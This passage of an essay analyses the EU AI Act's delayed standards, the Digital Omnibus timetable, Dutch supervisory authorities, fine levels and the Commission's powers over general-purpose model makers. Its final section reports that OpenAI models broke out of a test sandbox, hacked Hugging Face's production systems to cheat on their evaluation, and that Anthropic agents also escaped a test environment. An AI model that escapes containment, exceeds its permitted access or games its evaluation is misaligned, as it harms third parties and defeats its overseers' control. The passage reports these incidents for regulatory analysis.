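So it matters whether a small firm can obtain and understand the finished text, and whether it can help write it. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* treats complexity, accessibility, timing and stakeholder representation as separate issues in AI standardisation. Article 40 calls for balanced representation in the committees, but a company with fifteen employees can hardly spare one of them for years of meetings, even if the committees are open to it.

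### Why the standards are late

The first draft standard under the AI Act, prEN 18286, covers quality management systems, and its public consultation ended on 29 December 2025. It belongs to a programme covering ten subjects, including risk management, data, human oversight and cybersecurity. CEN and CENELEC decided in 2025 to speed up the work. ICTRecht expected them to adopt a further package in 2026 and 2027, after which the Commission could cite the standards. In late July 2026, ICTRecht reported that the standards were still unfinished.

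Part of the delay was predictable. The Commission sent its request more than a year before the final Act appeared, so the committee began work on requirements that could still change. It also had to adapt international standards written for companies to a European law that protects fundamental rights, which takes longer than agreeing on technical specifications such as the dimensions of a plug.

The Commission's guidance was late too. Article 6 gave it until 2 February 2026 to explain, with practical examples, which systems are high-risk, but it did not publish a draft until May. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, Niestadt (2026), of the European Parliament's research service, listed late standards, late compliance tools and the slow appointment of national authorities among the delays behind the proposal to amend the Act. The European Parliament and Council accepted that these delays had made the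 burden "heavier than expected". This admission matters to small firms because much of their difficulty came from how the institutions carried out the law rather than from its text.

### What a standard cannot decide

A more basic objection is that technical experts cannot settle questions of fundamental rights, even with plenty of time. The skin-cancer software shows why.

Suppose that 10% of patients in one group and 2% in another have melanoma. In both groups, the software finds 90% of the melanomas and correctly clears 90% of the healthy patients. Per 1,000 patients, it raises 90 correct alarms and 90 false ones in the first group, so half of the alarms are correct. In the second group, it raises 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so only about 16% are correct.

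The software treats the groups equally by one measure, but by another it leads to far more needless biopsies in the second group for each cancer it finds. The company could raise the alarm threshold for the second group, but the software would then miss more of that group's cancers. A standard can require the company to calculate and report both figures. Deciding which inequality is acceptable is a moral and legal judgement, and a committee that writes a number into a standard makes that judgement for everyone.

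Even so, a standard that forces companies to measure such differences would expose discrimination that nobody would otherwise have looked for. And if standards do not sufficiently address fundamental-rights concerns and no suitable standard is expected, Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to adopt its own "common specifications", which also give a presumption of conformity.

*Overzicht van grondrechtenbescherming in de AI verordening* (2025), a Dutch overview of fundamental-rights protection in the Act, takes a middle position. It finds that protection depends partly on how standards, guidelines and templates make the abstract duties concrete, but above all on the skills and capacity of providers, users and regulators. For the skin-cancer company, this means someone has to understand the two percentages and defend the choice between them, even if the company has a certificate.

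### The new timetable

The Omnibus appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later. It deals with the missing standards mainly by allowing more time to comply.

| Rules | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
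| Machine-readable marking by generative AI systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems for sexual images of people without their consent or of child abuse | None | 2 December 2026 |

The Commission had instead proposed that the high-risk rules start six or twelve months after it declared the necessary support ready, and no later than the dates now in the law. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, which are easier for a company to plan around but apply even if the standards aren't ready. If the standards on data and accuracy appeared in the spring of 2028, the skin-cancer company would have only a few months to apply them.

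Products already on sale get more generous treatment. Under recital 39, if the company lawfully sold one unit before the relevant date, it may go on selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, provided that the design does not change. (ICTRecht mentions a deadline of December 2030 for existing systems, but the recital contains no such general deadline. The date of 2 August 2030 that applies to the Dutch probation service comes from a special rule for systems meant for public authorities, which could also matter to a company that supplies public hospitals.)

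Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, warned before the final vote that this combination could leave some of the most sensitive systems permanently outside the Act. The concern is reasonable, because a later starting date lets companies put more systems on the market under the old rules. It also gives them a reason not to improve those systems. The skin-cancer company might put off a better model because a significant design change would subject its product to all the new duties at once. The product would still have to meet the Medical Device Regulation, but no comparable safety law covers recruitment software.

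The Omnibus thus deals fairly well with the complaint that the duties would take effect before firms had the means to meet them. It does less about overlapping rules, where medical-device makers must wait for decisions due in 2027, and least about the cost of the high-risk requirements themselves.

In the meantime, ICTRecht advises companies to follow the draft standards, apply relevant international ones and build quality and risk management into their work. This is sensible for the skin-cancer company, which needs most of those processes for its medical-device approval anyway. But neither a draft nor an international standard gives a presumption of conformity, so it would be unwise to pay for a certificate as proof of compliance with the AI Act. It would be cheaper to start by asking the notified body whether it intends to assess AI systems after January 2028 and what it would want to see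 in the file.

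## Can the Act be enforced?

To enforce the AI Act, regulators need legal powers, enough skilled staff, and rules clear enough for them to prove that a company broke the law. The Dutch government did not publish the draft law that would give its regulators those powers until April 2026. The European Commission has had full powers over the makers of large AI models since August 2026, but has had few people to use them.

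Engelfriet is not known to have written about enforcement under his own name, though he blogs so often that he may well have. The closest known text is *One AI Act, Multiple Supervisory Authorities*, an unsigned piece from his firm, ICTRecht. The firm welcomes the planned powers but doubts that the regulators will coordinate well and asks whether the government will pay for the extra staff.

### Who supervises whom

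The member states and the Commission share responsibility for enforcing the Act, which Marcelin (2026) calls a hybrid model in *Enforcement of the AI Act*. National market surveillance authorities check AI systems. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini.

The AI Office supervises the language model behind the garden furniture shop's chatbot, and a national authority supervises the chatbot itself. If one company makes both the model and the system, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the AI Office also supervises the system under Article 75.

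Member states had to appoint their authorities by 2 August 2025. The Netherlands missed that deadline, and its government opened a public consultation on the draft implementation act on 20 April 2026, more than eight months after the deadline (de Wijs, 2026, *Legislative proposal*). The draft names ten authorities. The table is based on de Wijs's summary and the chart in the government's letter to parliament (Officiële Bekendmakingen, *Verbinding in het toezicht via coordinatie, expertise en infrastructuur*).

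| Field | Proposed Dutch authority |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices, transparency and most high-risk uses, such as recruitment and education | Data Protection Authority (AP) |
| Credit scoring and insurance pricing, plus prohibited practices and transparency in finance | Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM) and the central bank (DNB) |
| Critical infrastructure | Inspectorate for Digital Infrastructure (RDI) and the transport inspectorate |
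| Medical devices | Health and Youth Care Inspectorate |
| Toys and gas appliances | Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority |
| Machinery | Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority and the Labour Inspectorate |
| Lifts and pressure equipment | Labour Inspectorate |
| Administration of justice | Procurator General at the Supreme Court and a senior judge at the Council of State |

The draft predates the Digital Omnibus, which removed most machinery from the Act's direct scope, so the government may have to revise that row.

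Dividing the work this way makes sense because an inspector who knows medical devices can learn about AI more easily than an AI specialist can learn about medical devices. Companies also keep a regulator they know. For the skin-cancer company, the health inspectorate would check both the device and the AI, while the AP would still oversee the handling of patients' photographs under the GDPR.

A bank would have a harder time, because it may answer to two regulators. The financial regulators would supervise the model that decides on loans, but in the chart their high-risk work covers only creditworthiness and insurance premiums. If the bank also used AI to rank job applicants, that system would apparently fall to the AP. The two regulators could then interpret the definition of an AI system differently within the same company. ICTRecht sees this risk of overlap and conflicting interpretations,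 and calls coordination the "litmus test" of the plan. The draft gives the AP and the RDI a coordinating role, but this does not oblige one regulator to accept another's reading of the law.

### What the Dutch regulators cannot do yet

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so its duties bind Dutch companies without any Dutch law. But Article 99 requires member states to lay down the rules on penalties, and the Dutch draft does this in Article 3.7. Until the draft becomes law, the AP cannot fine a vendor under the AI Act for having a chatbot that gives customers no notice that they are talking to a machine, although the duty to give that notice has applied since 2 August 2026.

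The consultation ran until 1 June 2026, according to the website SAIG. The government then had to process the responses and obtain the opinion of the Council of State, its legal adviser, before the House of Representatives and the Senate could vote. Neither chamber is known to have voted by early December 2026.

Some breaches will probably go unpunished as a result. Dutch administrative law allows a sanction only if a legal rule already described both the offence and the sanction when the conduct took place. A company that used a prohibited system in 2025 would have a strong defence against a fine if it stopped before the Dutch act takes effect, but not if it carried on afterwards.

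The delay does less harm to the supervision of high-risk systems, because the duties for recruitment, credit and similar uses start only in December 2027. Parliament still has time to pass the bill before then, though the regulators will also need time to hire and train people. The AP has already begun to give advice, and in August 2026 it warned certain organisations to start preparing for the assessment they must do before using high-risk systems (Monterie, 2026, *AP waarschuwt*).

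Regulators can also investigate AI under their existing powers. The justice inspectorate examined the probation service's OxRec software this way. The inspectorate could describe the defects and say which rules would apply, but could not impose the AI Act's fines.

### From a complaint to a recall

Suppose the bill passes, and in 2028 a rejected applicant complains to the AP that a recruitment tool ranks women lower. Article 85 lets anyone submit such a complaint. The AP has to take it into account in its supervision, but the Act doesn't entitle the applicant to a decision. The GDPR gives complainants stronger rights, since they can go to court if a privacy regulator fails to handle their complaint.

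The AP could begin with the technical file, which the provider must have ready. It could also test the tool from outside. The Dutch draft would let inspectors work under a fictitious identity, which ICTRecht compares to mystery shopping. An inspector could send in pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the rankings. This power is useful because the technical file describes how the provider tested the tool, not necessarily how the tool treats people now. The AP could demand the source code only if it needed the code to assess compliance and other ways of checking had been exhausted or proved insufficient.

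If the tool breaks the rules, Article 79 lets the AP order the provider to correct it, withdraw it from sale or recall it, normally within 15 working days. If the provider does not comply, the AP can restrict or ban the tool in the Netherlands and must tell the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the other countries must also take appropriate measures against the tool; otherwise, the Commission decides.

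Under Article 80, the authority can check a provider's claim that its system is exempt from the high-risk group, and can fine a provider that deliberately misclassified its system to avoid the duties. A provider that made an honest mistake gets the chance to correct it first, which matters while the boundaries of that group are unclear.

### How high are the fines?

*The EU AI Act's enforcement provisions part 3* (2024) calculates that the AI Act's highest fines are 1.75 times those of the GDPR. These fines apply only to prohibited practices. For breaches of the high-risk duties, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, below the GDPR's maximum of €20 million or 4%.

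The maximum fine is the higher of the two amounts for most companies, and the lower for SMEs, including start-ups. The table applies Article 99, as adopted in 2024, to a small firm with a turnover of €2 million and a large company with one of €2 billion.

| Breach | Fixed amount or share of turnover | Most the small firm can pay | Most the large company can pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | €35 million or 7% | €140,000 | €140 million |
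| High-risk or transparency duties | €15 million or 3% | €60,000 | €60 million |
| Misleading information to an authority | €7.5 million or 1% | €20,000 | €20 million |

For the small firm's high-risk breach, 3% of €2 million is €60,000. This is less than €15 million, so the maximum fine is €60,000. For the large company, 3% is €60 million, which is the maximum fine because it is more than €15 million.

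Mid-sized companies can face a higher maximum fine relative to their size. A company with 2,000 employees and a turnover of €300 million is not an SME. Three per cent of its turnover is €9 million, so the fixed maximum of €15 million applies, which is 5% of its turnover.

These are maximum fines, and authorities must consider the seriousness of the breach, its duration and the size of the company. The fear that a single mistake under the AI Act could cost a small firm millions is unfounded. The GDPR has no comparable rule for small firms, so the formal maximum for the same firm under the GDPR is €20 million, although those fines must also be proportionate.

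The authority can take a product off the market as well as fine its provider. Schoonewille (2026), in *Dutch Implementation Of The AI Act*, lists corrective orders and bans alongside the fines in the Dutch draft. A €60,000 fine alone may be too little, because meeting the high-risk requirements may cost a small provider more than that, and a cynical one might prefer to risk the fine. But the skin-cancer company has only one product, so a withdrawal would end all its sales.

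### What the GDPR suggests

Privacy regulators have already punished some uses of AI. Financier Worldwide's *GDPR enforcement* (2026) describes the GDPR as the EU's first effective enforcement framework for AI, because so many AI systems process personal data. In 2024 the AP fined the American company Clearview AI €30.5 million for building a database of faces from photographs on the internet, a practice the AI Act now prohibits.

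The Clearview case also shows that new fining powers do not ensure that a regulator can collect a fine from a foreign company. Clearview has no office in the EU, and it called the decision unenforceable. A regulator can keep a foreign product off the European market more easily than it can collect money abroad.

Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country where a company has its main EU office usually leads cross-border cases. This "one-stop shop" gives a company one main point of contact, but it has left a few countries, especially Ireland, with most of the big cases against technology companies. The AI Act has no such system for national authorities. Sven Stevenson, the AP's director of AI supervision, has discussed its absence with the regulatory news service MLex. A Dutch authority does not have to wait for an Irish one before acting against a recruitment tool, which should make enforcement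 faster. But the provider may have to answer questions from several countries about the same product.

### Too few people, or unclear rules?

Dutch regulators have worried about staff for years. MLex reported in *Dutch capacity to enforce EU's AI Act is in doubt* that an AP board member had told lawmakers the AP might not be ready to enforce the Act. The AP and the RDI, working with twenty other regulators, also advised the government to provide enough money and people in time, as Computable reported before the first rules took effect in 2025. These warnings are weak evidence of how many people the regulators need, because regulators have an interest in asking for larger budgets. But ten authorities will each need someone who understands both the law and the technology, and such people are scarce and expensive.

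Even with more staff, an authority would find it hard to fine a provider for inadequate accuracy. It has to show what level would have been "appropriate", and the harmonised standards that should help with this are unfinished. A well-funded company could contest the authority's answer for years.

The vague definition causes trouble even earlier, when organisations decide whether their software is AI. In March 2026 the AP found that they often mislabel AI systems as mere algorithms (MLex, *Speed up AI Act implementation, Dutch data watchdog urges government*, 2026). An organisation that does not regard its software as AI will not prepare a technical file for it, and the authority may hear of the software only when something goes wrong. The AP and the RDI plan a regulatory sandbox, in which organisations can test systems and get guidance. This could settle some doubtful cases without a fine,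 but only for organisations that suspect the Act may apply to them.

### The Commission and the AI companies

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the Commission could not investigate the models' makers, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself and request access to it. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

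The unit that evaluates the models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is few compared with the staff of the companies it has to check, but only a few companies make models with systemic risk, and the Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate models. The unit could examine a handful of models thoroughly but would struggle if several serious incidents happened at once. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the EU would keep enforcing its rules.

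The first serious case arose before the new powers began. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, including its flagship Sol, had broken out of a secure test environment. They used an unknown flaw in other software to reach the internet and then hacked the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Stan, they did this to cheat on their evaluation.

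Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has also disclosed that agents left a test environment and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported that by mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both as soon as that month. These reports mention no decision or fine under the Act.

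Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no authority over such incidents, because Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before the company places it on the market. That argument is serious for an unreleased model in an internal test, but much weaker for a model that customers could already use at the time. Article 55 also requires makers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce dangers that arise from a model's development, not just its use.

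The Commission could reply that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and that Hugging Face's systems counted as such conditions. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended a trial on Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI could add that the Commission had no power to impose fines in July. The Commission may therefore find it easier to order better safeguards for future tests than to punish the July incident. If the exemption covers unreleased models completely, a company could keep its most capable model in-house, and the AI Office could do little about it until its release.
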